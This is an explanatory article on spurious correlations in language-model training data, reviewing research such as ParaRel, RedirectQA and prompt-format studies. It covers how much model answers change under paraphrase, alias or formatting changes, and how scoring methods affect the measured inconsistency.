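# Spurious correlations in language model training data and why rephrasing a question changes the answer

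## What is a spurious correlation, and what would it mean for a model to know a fact?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data that predicts the right answer there but is not what makes the answer right. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text in which particular words, names and sentence structures often occur together. One explanation for their factual errors is that they answer from these surface associations rather than from knowledge of the fact. Anyone can test this explanation by asking the same question in another grammatical form. If the explanation is correct, the answer may change even though the fact has not.

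### Learning by prediction

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives the standard formula for the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as the sum over all positions of −log p(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁), where xₖ is the token at position k. In the sentence "Seinfeld originally aired on NBC", if the model gives NBC a probability of 0.5 after the first four words, that position adds about 0.69 to the loss (in natural logarithms), compared with about 0.11 at a probability of 0.9.

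That sum has no term for truth. The loss falls if the model learns which network aired the programme, but it also falls if the model learns only that NBC is a common word after "aired on". *CausalFlip* (2026), a benchmark of causal judgement, points out that the objective rewards any regularity that improves prediction, including spurious ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) traces some errors to the fitting itself, and on its analysis even a well-trained model should produce certain kinds of error. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, but it would be very poor at matching the distribution of human text, which is the aim of this stage of training.

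Models also need associations to produce true sentences. For example, text about Seinfeld mentions NBC because NBC broadcast the show. So we learn very little about whether a model knows a fact by showing that its answer depends on an association, unless we also identify which association it is.

### Triples, patterns and paraphrases

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Seinfeld, originally aired on, NBC). A pattern is a sentence with slots that expresses one relation, such as "[X] originally aired on [Y]". To question a model, a researcher puts the subject in the first slot and has the model fill in the second. A paraphrase expresses the same meaning with different words or grammar, such as "[X] premiered on [Y]". Both patterns come from *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues,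 2021), which collects 328 patterns for 38 relations. A model is inconsistent if it completes "Seinfeld originally aired on" with NBC but "Seinfeld premiered on" with ABC. Consistency, which has a formal score, requires only that the answers agree, so a model that answered ABC both times would be consistent but wrong.

Suppose the training text contained "premiered on ABC" more often than "premiered on" with any other network. That pattern would help a model predict the text overall, but it would give the wrong answer for Seinfeld. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, divides a task's inputs into those relevant to solving it in the intended way and all the others. A correlation between the answer and one of the other inputs is spurious. A model takes a shortcut only when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. Because the spurious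 correlation is a property of the data and the shortcut is a property of the model, counting words in a training set is not enough to show that a model takes a shortcut.

The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that come from how the text was gathered. The ABC correlation would be the first kind if ABC really did launch more programmes than its rivals, and the second if people who write about ABC merely write more. Either kind can mislead a model, even when the training data also contains the relevant information. One reason the survey gives is that the shortcut may be easier to learn. Another is that the relevant feature may be noisier, so the shortcut is the better predictor within the training data.

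### Four ways to change a prompt

"The same question in other words" covers at least four different operations, and they do not preserve meaning equally well.

A change of syntax rearranges the sentence but keeps the content words as far as possible. For example, "NBC originally aired Seinfeld" becomes "Seinfeld was originally aired by NBC". *What Is a Paraphrase?* (Bhagat and Hovy, 2013) lists 25 operations that produce paraphrases and singles out the switch between active and passive as one that often preserves meaning most strictly.

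Replacing a word with a synonym preserves meaning less exactly. "Google bought YouTube" and "Google acquired YouTube" mean nearly the same thing, but a synonym swap can also turn "slim" into "skinny", or a bus that seats 40 students into one that crams them in. Bhagat and Hovy call such near-equivalents quasi-paraphrases. When they had two annotators judge sentences produced by each operation, 95 percent of synonym swaps were still accepted, compared with 85 percent of changes of voice, though with about ten sentences per operation, that difference is only one sentence.

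The Seinfeld pair belongs mostly to this looser kind, and Elazar and colleagues say that they work with quasi-paraphrases. Their annotators accepted 95.5 percent of the pairs they checked. A typical relation has between eight and nine patterns, which contain on average 4.7 distinct syntactic forms and 6.0 distinct wordings. Because both grammar and vocabulary vary within such a set, disagreement among a model's answers cannot be attributed to grammar alone.

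One way to rephrase a question is to change only the name of the entity, for example from Pelé to Edson Arantes do Nascimento. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) uses Wikipedia's redirect pages to build a dataset of such swaps, keeping the triple and the correct answer fixed. Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered actor for Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. The reverse also happened, with the model giving the wrong sport, baseball, for José García Castro and the right one, soccer, for the same man under the name Pepillo II. Across 13 models, including GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 3, differences in spelling or punctuation did the least harm, while aliases and abbreviations did much more.

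These swaps preserve the fact in question, but answering correctly can also require knowing a second fact. Somebody may know what David Guetta does for a living without knowing that Jack Back is the same person. A wrong answer under an alias may therefore mean that the model doesn't know the two names refer to the same person, which is a different failing from sensitivity to wording.

Formatting is the strictest case. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines a small grammar of prompt layouts that differ only in separators, spacing, capitalization and option numbering, so they all mean the same thing by construction. The models of the time were sensitive even to these changes, and on one classification task LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by as much as 76 percentage points between equivalent layouts.

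### Where the worry came from

Spurious correlations became a central concern in language research through natural language inference. In this task, a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must determine whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To build the SNLI dataset, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each of these three cases.

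Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. It chose the right label for 67 percent of the SNLI test set, compared with 34 percent for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources, it reached about 53 percent. The classifier could do this because the workers' wording often correlated with the label. When asked to write a contradiction, many used "nobody", "never" or "nothing". "Cat" also signalled contradiction, probably because so many of the premises described photographs of dogs. Gururangan and colleagues called these patterns annotation artifacts and showed that competitive systems benefited from them. The best of the three they tested scored 93 percent on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only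 classifier got right and 73 percent on the rest.

A year later, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) turned from single words to sentence structure in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that models had adopted three rules of thumb. The broadest is that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of words from the premise. The second limits this to unbroken stretches of the premise, and the third to complete grammatical units within it. For example, every word of the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" appears in the premise "The judge was paid by the actor", so the broadest rule correctly predicts entailment. If the premise is instead "The actor was paid by the judge", the rule still predicts entailment, which is now wrong.

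In the MultiNLI training set, the word-overlap rule was right about nine times in ten, with 2,158 cases supporting it and 261 contradicting it. Even the exceptions gave a model little reason to abandon the rule, because in 133 of them the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, and a model could handle those with a second rule of thumb about negation. To distinguish such rules from real inference, McCoy and colleagues generated test sentences on which the rules fail. Four systems that did well on the ordinary test mostly scored below 10 percent on these sentences, where guessing would give 50 percent. BERT, one of the four and then among the strongest language models, scored zero when the hypothesis simply swapped the premise's subject and object.

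There is good reason to blame the training data more than the model. Other work had found that BERT handled subject–verb agreement well, which requires telling subjects from objects. In McCoy's experiments, models failed less often once the training set included examples that broke the rules. But these models were classifiers trained to predict a few labels on a dataset with known quirks. A model trained on a large share of the web has no such labels to exploit, so the result may not carry over. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) investigates whether generative language models have a related problem, linking a sentence's grammatical template to a subject area.

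### A dispute about the definition

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) gives the broadest definition of a spurious correlation, which covers every correlation between a single input feature and the label in a language-understanding task. For example, the word "amazing" in a film review usually goes with praise, but a competent reader knows that negation or sarcasm can reverse it and judges the whole sentence. In a dataset fit to test understanding, then, every label should be equally likely given any one word. With two labels, this means p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ.

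They also showed how easily real data departs from this. If a person collects reviews from a balanced source but discards negative reviews containing "amazing" with probability r and draws again, all the positive reviews with the word survive, along with a fraction 1 − r of the negative ones. Among the remaining reviews with the word, the positive share is therefore 1/(2 − r), which is 0.5 with no bias, two thirds at r = 0.5, and 1 at r = 1. Collecting more data the same way leaves this share unchanged and makes the correlation easier to detect. By their formula, at a test threshold of two standard errors, the imbalance becomes detectable at 60 percent for a word that occurs 100 times and at 51 percent for one that occurs 10,000 times.

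*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) replied with a toy grammar. Each sentence consists of a food, a verb phrase that may contain a negation, and a description, as in "The pizza / was not / too greasy". By design, only the last two parts determine whether the review is positive. The grammar pairs pizza with a positive opinion, and sushi with a negative one, with probability (1 + α)/4 each. The two opposite pairings have probability (1 − α)/4 each. At α = 0.6, four in five pizza sentences express a positive opinion. "Pizza" then predicts positive sentiment well, but the correlation is spurious in the classic causal sense because replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes a sentence's sentiment.

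The same grammar can also produce the reverse case, in which a feature matters but doesn't correlate with the label. If negated and plain verb phrases are equally common in positive and negative reviews, neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts the label by itself, although adding or removing either one can change it. Even in this tiny grammar, the Gardner condition holds only when all the probabilities balance exactly, so nearly every realistic dataset will violate it, usually for harmless reasons. Eisenstein concludes that identifying the correlations that threaten a system requires knowledge of the subject.

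The disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful for sorting reviews, but they object to treating it as evidence of understanding. The wider field has not settled on either view. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined 65 papers and found very few that used a causal definition. Researchers tended to object to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, was not one a human would use, or did social harm.

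The Gardner criterion doesn't work unchanged for factual questions, because it would count the link between the name Seinfeld and the answer NBC as spurious, and a model has to learn exactly that link. Eisenstein's test, whether changing the feature changes the right answer, works better. Replacing Seinfeld with Homeland changes the right answer to Showtime, so the name matters. If the question is still about Seinfeld but says "premiered on" instead of "originally aired on", the right answer is still NBC. If a model's answer changes with that rewording, something other than the fact is affecting it.

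### Two standards for knowing

Whether such a model knows that Seinfeld was on NBC depends on how strictly we define knowing. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) explains that in much of the early research, researchers usually gave a model a sentence with a blank and credited it with the fact if it filled the blank correctly. In the paper's example, a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. This model knows the capital of Germany if one correct wording is enough, but not if it must give the right answer in every equivalent phrasing.

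The gap between the two standards can be large. In tests by Elazar and colleagues, BERT-large found the right object with at least one pattern for 65.7 percent of triples, and with every pattern for 29.5 percent. Both figures need some care because the model chose from a closed list of possible answers for each relation, and with several guesses from a short list, some will be right by chance. A model can also meet the stricter standard by luck. A baseline that ignores the subject and always names the relation's most common object passes each standard for about 23 percent of triples.

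*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the two standards separate names. A model encodes a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one context like those it was trained on, and knows the fact only if it correctly answers every question in a set of equivalent questions. The set includes reversed questions as well as paraphrases, so a model must answer both where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. By these measures, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encode 95 to 98 percent of the facts tested but fail to recall 25 to 33 percent when they must answer without intermediate reasoning.

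## How often do models change their answer when only the wording changes?

In 2021, the best model on ParaRel, a benchmark that much of the later work builds on, gave matching answers to about three in five pairs of paraphrases. Newer models do better, but they still get some questions wrong when the wording changes. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored roughly a quarter to a third lower on two sets of factual questions when a question counted as correct only if the model answered every version of it correctly.

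### Building ParaRel

ParaRel, the pattern collection that includes the two Seinfeld examples, has between two and twenty patterns for each relation. Elazar and colleagues started from LAMA, an earlier test of factual knowledge with one pattern per relation. They added paraphrases from LPAQA, a collection other researchers had generated automatically, after removing the ones that changed the meaning. They also searched Wikipedia for sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact, turned some into patterns, and wrote more themselves. Two more experts corrected the list and dropped any pattern they couldn't agree on.

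Graduate students in language processing then judged whether pairs of filled-in patterns meant the same thing. Their judgements matched the intended answer for 98.3 percent of the 61 control pairs, which combined patterns from different relations, and for a slightly lower percentage of the real paraphrases. Both rates are probably a little too high, because only one student judged each pair and students whose judgement differed from the intended answer got a second chance.

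Synonyms are the most common kind of change in ParaRel. In a sample of 100 accepted pairs, 41 involved a synonym, such as "died in" and "expired at", and seven involved a switch between active and passive voice.

The facts come from T-REx, a dataset that links entries in a knowledge base to Wikipedia text. Elazar and colleagues tested seven versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which are trained to fill in blanks. For each fact, they put the subject into a pattern and left a blank for the object. They kept only the 26,813 facts whose object was a single token for every model, because a blank holds one token.

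They also limited the possible answers for each relation to the objects that occur in its data. With its whole vocabulary available, a model might complete "Showtime originally aired on" with "tv", which is reasonable English but doesn't name a network. Under the restriction, the answer to a birthplace question had to be Paris, London, Tokyo or another listed place. This makes the test easier because a model has fewer ways to vary its answer, although the next section shows that scoring choices can also create disagreement.

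Seven of the relations allow more than one correct answer. Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria, for example, so a model could name one country and then the other without contradicting itself. The consistency score covers only the other 31 relations.

### Counting the pairs

If a relation has n patterns, each fact produces n answers and n(n − 1)/2 pairs of answers. Consistency is the share of those pairs in which the two answers match. For example, if a model answers A, A, A and B to four patterns, three of the six pairs match, all of them between A answers, so its consistency is 50 percent.

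In that example, 75 percent of the answers were the same, but the score was only 50 percent. The size of this gap depends on the number of patterns. With eight patterns and one odd answer, 21 of 28 pairs match, so the score is 75 percent. Elazar and colleagues average over the facts in each relation and then over the relations, so a relation with few facts counts as much as one with many.

BERT-large's consistency varied from fact to fact. It gave the birthplace of the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw as Amsterdam after "was born in", Madagascar after "is native to" and Luxembourg with a third pattern. No two answers match, so these three patterns score zero. For the maker of the Nissan Livina Geniss, it answered Nissan once and Renault twice, which scores one in three because only one of the three possible pairs of answers matches. It named Microsoft as the creator of Yahoo! Messenger with all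 three patterns shown, which earns a perfect score even though the answer is wrong.

The table gives the averages in percent. Accuracy here means choosing the right object with LAMA's original pattern.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Right on every pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.8 | 58.5 | 27.0 |
| BERT-large | 48.1 | 61.1 | 29.5 |
| BERT-large, whole-word masking | 48.7 | 60.9 | 29.3 |
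| RoBERTa-base | 39.0 | 52.1 | 16.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2 | 56.3 | 22.5 |
| ALBERT-base | 29.8 | 49.8 | 16.7 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7 | 52.1 | 23.8 |
| Always the commonest answer | 23.1 | 100.0 | 23.1 |

BERT-large had the highest consistency, giving matching answers to 61.1 percent of pairs of wordings. A model that gave its usual answer to 78 percent of wordings and scattered the rest would score about the same, because 0.78 × 0.78 is about 0.61. Under that simple assumption, about 22 percent of wordings produce an unusual answer, rather than 39 percent.

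Consistency also varied widely between relations. BERT-large was 92 percent consistent on which country a city is the capital of, but only 44 percent on who owns something. It was more consistent on facts that it got right with at least one pattern (65.2 percent) than on facts that it never got right (48.1 percent), though even for the facts it got right at least once, about a third of the pairs disagreed.

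Elazar and colleagues were surprised that BERT did better than RoBERTa, which was the stronger model on most other tasks. They suggest this is because BERT was trained mainly on Wikipedia, while RoBERTa and ALBERT were also trained on a lot of other text that may have contradicted Wikipedia. They didn't test this explanation separately.

### Why a program that knows nothing scores 100 percent

The last row of the table gives the results for a program that always names the relation's most common object. Its consistency is perfect because it gives the same answer to every pattern. It also got every pattern right more often than three of the seven language models did.

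High consistency is evidence of knowledge only if accuracy is also high. A model could become more consistent by relying less on the subject of the question, and BERT moved in this direction when Elazar and colleagues trained it only to give the same answer across paraphrases. Low consistency is easier to interpret because it shows that the wording affects the answer.

In a set of RoBERTa models trained on different amounts of text, higher consistency didn't always accompany higher accuracy. The model trained on one million tokens had a consistency of 37.1 percent, compared with 29.8 percent for the one trained on ten million and 31.5 percent for the one trained on a hundred million, but its accuracy was the lowest of the three, at 11.2 percent. It also had far fewer parameters, so the amount of training text may not explain the difference, but its higher consistency clearly didn't come from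 having learned more facts. The model trained on a billion tokens scored much higher on both measures, with 50.6 percent consistency and 38.0 percent accuracy.

### When only the syntax differs

To isolate the effect of grammar, Elazar and colleagues ran every pattern through a parser, a program that identifies the grammatical links between words. They counted two patterns as having the same syntax if the chain of links from subject to object was identical. They then looked only at pairs that used the same words.

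BERT-large's answers matched in 67.5 percent of pairs when the syntax differed and in 78.7 percent when it was the same. Pairs with the same syntax can still differ in tense or word order, as "is developed by" differs from "was developed by". Small changes like these produced a different answer in about a fifth of the same-syntax pairs, and changing the syntax raised the disagreement by another 11 percentage points.

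All seven models showed a gap in the same direction, ranging from 8 to 18 points. The exact size of the gap is less certain because the two scores come from different sets of patterns, and BERT-large's score for pairs with different syntax varied widely between relations (standard deviation 30 points). The different sets of patterns also mean that neither score is directly comparable with the overall 61.1 percent. Still, this is good evidence that grammar alone could change the answers of models from that period.

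### Do larger models do better?

The first ParaRel test used models with at most a few hundred million parameters, which is small by later standards. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (Hagström, Saynova and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test on LLaMA, a family of general text models with up to 65 billion parameters.

Hagström and colleagues first cleaned ParaRel by removing every subject that appeared more than once in a relation, because such duplicates can make a question ambiguous. ParaRel included two cars called the Audi R8, a racing car and a sports car, and the name alone doesn't show which one a question is about. It also listed both Sony and Nintendo as the producer of the SNES-CD, a games console, so no single answer could be right for both entries. They dropped the relation for official languages because 280 of its 900 entries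 were duplicates. The revised benchmark, ParaRel*, has 30 relations and 21,830 facts.

On ParaRel*, BERT-large had a consistency of 60 percent. LLaMA's rose from 67 percent at 7 billion parameters to 71 percent at 65 billion, a little over one point per doubling in size. At one point per doubling, reaching 90 percent would take 19 more doublings, or about half a million times as many parameters. Hagström and colleagues found that the gains were already shrinking as the models grew. A much smaller model that looked up Wikipedia passages before answering was more consistent than any of the LLaMA models.

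LLaMA-65B got 75 percent of facts right with the original pattern, 27 points more than BERT-large, but its consistency was only 11 points higher. The two models differ in training text and design as well as size, so size may not explain the full 11-point difference in consistency.

### Changing only the name

ParaRel keeps the subject's name fixed and varies the rest of the sentence, while RedirectQA, the dataset by Nishida and colleagues, varies only the name. They took facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, for 16 relations such as occupation and birthplace. They took other names for each subject from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article on The New York Times.

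Some redirects aren't alternative names. A book's title, for example, may lead to the article on its author. Nishida and colleagues therefore chose 33 types of redirect by hand and removed names that also belong to something else in Wikidata. This left 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs of questions. One question in each pair uses the title of the Wikipedia article, which they treat as the standard name, and the other uses a redirect. They count a flip when a model is right under one name and wrong under the other. Two different wrong answers don't count as a flip, so the measure is more lenient than ParaRel's.

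In a pilot with an older set of questions, Pythia-12B flipped on 23.7 percent of 14,489 pairs, and the rate was much higher when it answered correctly with the standard name. It did so in 7,106 pairs, and in 2,821 of those, or 40 percent, it answered incorrectly with the other name. In the remaining 7,383 pairs it answered incorrectly with the standard name, and in 608 of those, or 8 percent, it answered correctly with the other name. It was wrong under both names in almost half of all the pairs, which therefore count as consistent.

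Anyone testing the model with only standard names would have concluded that it lacked the facts in these 608 cases. Some are probably lucky guesses, since a few occupations and sports cover a large share of people. But Wikipedia's editors choose article titles for human readers, and the facts may not usually have appeared under those titles in the model's training text.

In the main experiment, initialisms such as NYT were especially difficult, while longer versions of a name caused fewer flips, possibly because they often contain the familiar name. The flip rate for misspellings and other common errors was between the rates for spelling variants and aliases. Pythia-12B correctly identified Stan Coveleski as a baseball player but called him an actor when the question spelled his name Covaleski.

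Within several model families, larger models changed their answers less often, though not for every type of name. A larger model from one family could still change its answers more often than a smaller model from another. GPT-4o-mini and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 also changed answers. The pattern was much the same when Nishida and colleagues reworded the questions.

Nishida and colleagues tested whether failures under an alias occur because the model hasn't learned that the two names refer to the same thing. They asked Pythia-12B questions such as whether NYT is an initialism for The New York Times. It answered correctly for 33 percent of the true pairs and 71 percent of the false ones, an average of 52 percent, where guessing would give 50. So it often failed to confirm the link, though it may just be poor at yes-or-no questions. Failure to learn the link can't be the whole explanation,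 because initialisms caused more flips than long names, even though the two scored about equally on this test.

Word counts from the training text suggest that models share some knowledge between different names for the same person or thing. If a model stored facts separately under each name, its accuracy for a name should depend only on how often that name appeared. Nishida and colleagues compared this count with the number of times the text mentioned the person or thing under any name. For Pythia-12B's answers under alternative names, accuracy had a correlation of 0.146 with total mentions when the name's own count was held constant, and 0.064 with the name's own count when total mentions were held constant. For standard names, the figures were 0.148 and almost exactly zero. These correlations are small, but they are consistent with a fact learned under one name becoming partly available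 under others.

### Free answers from newer models

ParaRel's list of possible answers suits models that fill in blanks, but people ask chatbots open questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests free-form answers from 13 models, including several from OpenAI and six sizes of Qwen 3. Two of its four question sets test facts. SimpleQA contains short, often obscure questions, each with one checkable answer, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

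GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings. Faghih and colleagues discarded those nearly identical to the original, then used two automatic checks to remove any that changed the meaning. Human annotators agreed with the outcome for 92 to 98 percent of about 1,250 pairs, depending on the question set. Other language models labelled each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. Faghih and colleagues switched off the random choice of tokens so that a change in the answer would come from the change in wording.

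Average accuracy hardly changed, partly because gains and losses cancelled out. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 was right on 38.3 percent of the original questions. When Faghih and colleagues instead took the most common label across all the wordings of each question, the model was right on 38.4 percent. With this method, 11.3 percent of the questions it had originally got right became wrong, and 7.2 percent of the others became right. The two changes were almost equal in number because the second group had more questions.

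The next table compares how often models answer a question correctly in one wording with how often they answer it correctly in every wording. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of correct answers that stayed correct under every rewording.

| Model and questions | Right on original wording (%) | Right on every wording (%) | Share that survived (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, ParaRel | 48.1 | 29.5 | 61 |
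| LLaMA-65B, ParaRel* | 75 | 43 | 57 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8 | 7.6 | 38 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 | 25.0 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 58.5 | 77 |

The rows use different facts and different numbers of wordings, and each extra wording is another chance to fail, so small differences in the last column mean little. GPT-4o's figure is low partly because it often declined to answer. It declined more than half of the original SimpleQA questions, and it could lose a correct answer by declining a reworded one. More accurate models haven't reliably kept a larger share of their correct answers when the wording changed. On obscure facts, GPT-4.1 kept about the same share as BERT-large had on ParaRel, although BERT-large only had to choose from a list.

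Two wordings of the same question received different labels 10 percent of the time for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA and 14 percent on SimpleQA. On ParaRel's main score, which is calculated in a similar way, BERT-large's answers differed in 39 percent of pairs. These figures are hard to compare directly because the measure used for GPT-4.1 is more lenient. It pairs each wording with itself as well as with the others, so the answers A, A, A and B would give a disagreement of 37.5 percent instead of 50. It also treats any two wrong answers as the same.

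The improvement on TruthfulQA still holds after these corrections. GPT-4.1 was wrong on only about 15 percent of wordings, so even if all its wrong answers differed, the disagreement would stay below about 30 percent. The improvement on SimpleQA may not hold, because GPT-4.1 was wrong about half the time there and its wrong answers may have varied a great deal.

A model can have low disagreement because it declines to answer, just as a program can by always giving the most common answer. Qwen-2.5 7B had a disagreement of only 3 percent on SimpleQA, among the lowest of all the models, because it declined to answer 97 percent of the questions.

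### Grammar and vocabulary in newer models

For newer models, changing the vocabulary seems to lower accuracy more than changing the grammar. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested each kind of change separately on 23 models, using MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 points on average, compared with 1.64 points for syntactic changes such as a switch from active to passive. GPT-5-mini, which scored 80.0 percent on the original questions, lost 9.3 points with synonyms and 1.8 points with syntactic changes.

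The figure for synonyms probably overstates sensitivity to wording. In the example that Kostić and colleagues give, the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow is reworded from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". A student who knew the theory well might hesitate over that. The figure for syntax, 1.64 points, may be too low because it is a net loss, in which questions that a model newly gets right cancel out ones that it newly gets wrong.

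Larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones on MMLU, apparently the reverse of the LLaMA result, but some of the smallest models started too close to chance to lose much. Llama-3.2-1B started at 25.7 percent on four-option questions, where guessing would score about 25 percent. On SQuAD, where the model is given a passage containing the answer, larger models tended to lose less.

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.4 (released in 2026) on 350 logic questions and four reformulations of each. When they changed a question to the passive voice, GPT-5.4 answered both versions correctly in 98.7 percent of cases, compared with about 94 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. Changes involving negation caused more errors, particularly for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. It answered both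 versions correctly in only 72.4 percent of cases when Gu and Chen replaced a rule such as "if it is raining, then the ground is wet" with its equivalent "if the ground is not wet, then it is not raining".

These questions require little recall, because most of them state everything a model needs and others ask about well-known facts, such as whether cats are mammals. Some of the versions that Gu and Chen label passive also aren't grammatically passive, such as one that asks whether the statement "cats are mammals" is accurate. But a current model that can read the relevant facts, or knows them very well, rarely changes its answer because of a simple change in grammar.

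ParaRel's 2021 scores are therefore out of date as estimates of how current models handle ordinary rewording of easy questions. How much has changed for obscure facts is less clear. The closest comparison here is GPT-4.1's results on SimpleQA, but OpenAI has released several stronger models since. Calderon and colleagues found recall failures in GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which suggests that the problem remains, although their test also included reversed questions, and those are harder than paraphrases.

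### Disagreement without any rewording

Chatbots normally pick each token partly at random, so they can contradict themselves even when a user repeats a question word for word. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) measured this by giving models each of 270 prompts about computer security and privacy ten times. A prompt counted as consistent if its ten answers supported one another more often than not. GPT 5.5 was consistent on 97.0 percent of prompts, Gemini 3.1 on 94.4 percent and Claude 4.7 on 92.2 percent. On one inconsistent prompt, Claude 4.7 said in one run that HTTPS, the secure web protocol, guarantees both encryption and the identity of the site's domain, and in another that it guarantees only encryption.

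If a test leaves this randomness on, it has to compare rewording a prompt with repeating it unchanged. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) made this comparison with 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu, running each of five reformulations 30 times. For 13 of the 15 questions, GPT-5's answers were more alike across the reformulations than across repeats of a single prompt. Gemini 3 Flash showed no significant difference. Rewording added no general instability in this test, but the reformulations varied how the model should reason, for instance step by step or by intuition, and the scores measured how similar whole answers were in meaning. Two long answers can be very similar overall and still disagree about one fact, as Claude's two answers about HTTPS did.

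## How much of the disagreement comes from the way answers are scored?

Scoring methods account for much of the reported disagreement, especially on multiple-choice tests. In one study, some models that seemed to depend heavily on the prompt scored much more consistently when another language model marked their replies. But when people marked them, the answers to about a quarter of the questions still switched between right and wrong depending on the prompt.

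### The case that researchers overstate sensitivity

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the evaluation. They tested four open models with seven to nine billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of their six benchmarks are multiple-choice science tests: ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and the graduate-level GPQA Diamond. The others are NarrativeQA (questions about stories), MATH (competition problems) and SimpleQA.

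For each benchmark, they used 12 templates for the text surrounding a question. A multiple-choice template might label the options A to D or 1 to 4, and might ask for a full sentence or just end with "Response:". On SimpleQA, only the instruction before the question varied. The questions never changed, so this is a milder test than rewording them.

In many multiple-choice evaluations, a program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options and treats the most probable one as its answer, without reading a reply. One of the 12 templates asks for a reply of the form "I have chosen option B". The model's most likely next word is then "I", so comparing the probabilities of the four letters at that point ranks continuations that the model was unlikely to write. ParaRel can have a similar problem. After "Seinfeld premiered on", a date is as natural as a network, so a model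 may give every network a low probability, and small differences then determine which one counts as its answer.

The wording of the options also affects scores. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, found that models tend to prefer "Streak test" to "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile". They trained one model on English documents and another on the same documents translated into Spanish and back. Under likelihood scoring, the first model led on ARC-Easy by 72.3 percent to 70.0. When the researchers gave each option up to six wordings and kept its best score, the lead shrank to 70.4 percent against 70.3. The translation may have lost some facts, but a gap caused by missing knowledge should have remained after the change in scoring. The correction is imperfect. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing how a passage continues, it turned the first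 model's lead of 4.4 points into a deficit of 1.3.

Matching written answers word by word causes similar errors. The usual score for NarrativeQA counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets only half credit when the reference answer is "50 years".

Hua and colleagues replaced these methods with a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the reference answer and the model's reply and decided whether the two answers matched. Under likelihood scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its average was 90 percent and the standard deviation half a point. (They also give a range of 17 points with the judge, which must be a slip, because 12 scores with that standard deviation can't be more than about 2.5 points apart.)

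The ranking of the models also changed less from one template to another. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when two templates put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The last column comes from a separate check by human annotators.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, usual scoring | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates (%) |
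|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68 |
| SimpleQA | – | 0.81 | 88 |

The first three rows compare only the four open models. MATH also supports the argument, because its usual scoring program already recognises equivalent mathematical expressions and the judge made almost no difference there. The effect also appears in an older model, Llama 2 (2023), where the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8. Calderon and colleagues also found no significant difference between phrasings on WikiProfile, their set of factual questions.

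### Answers that change anyway

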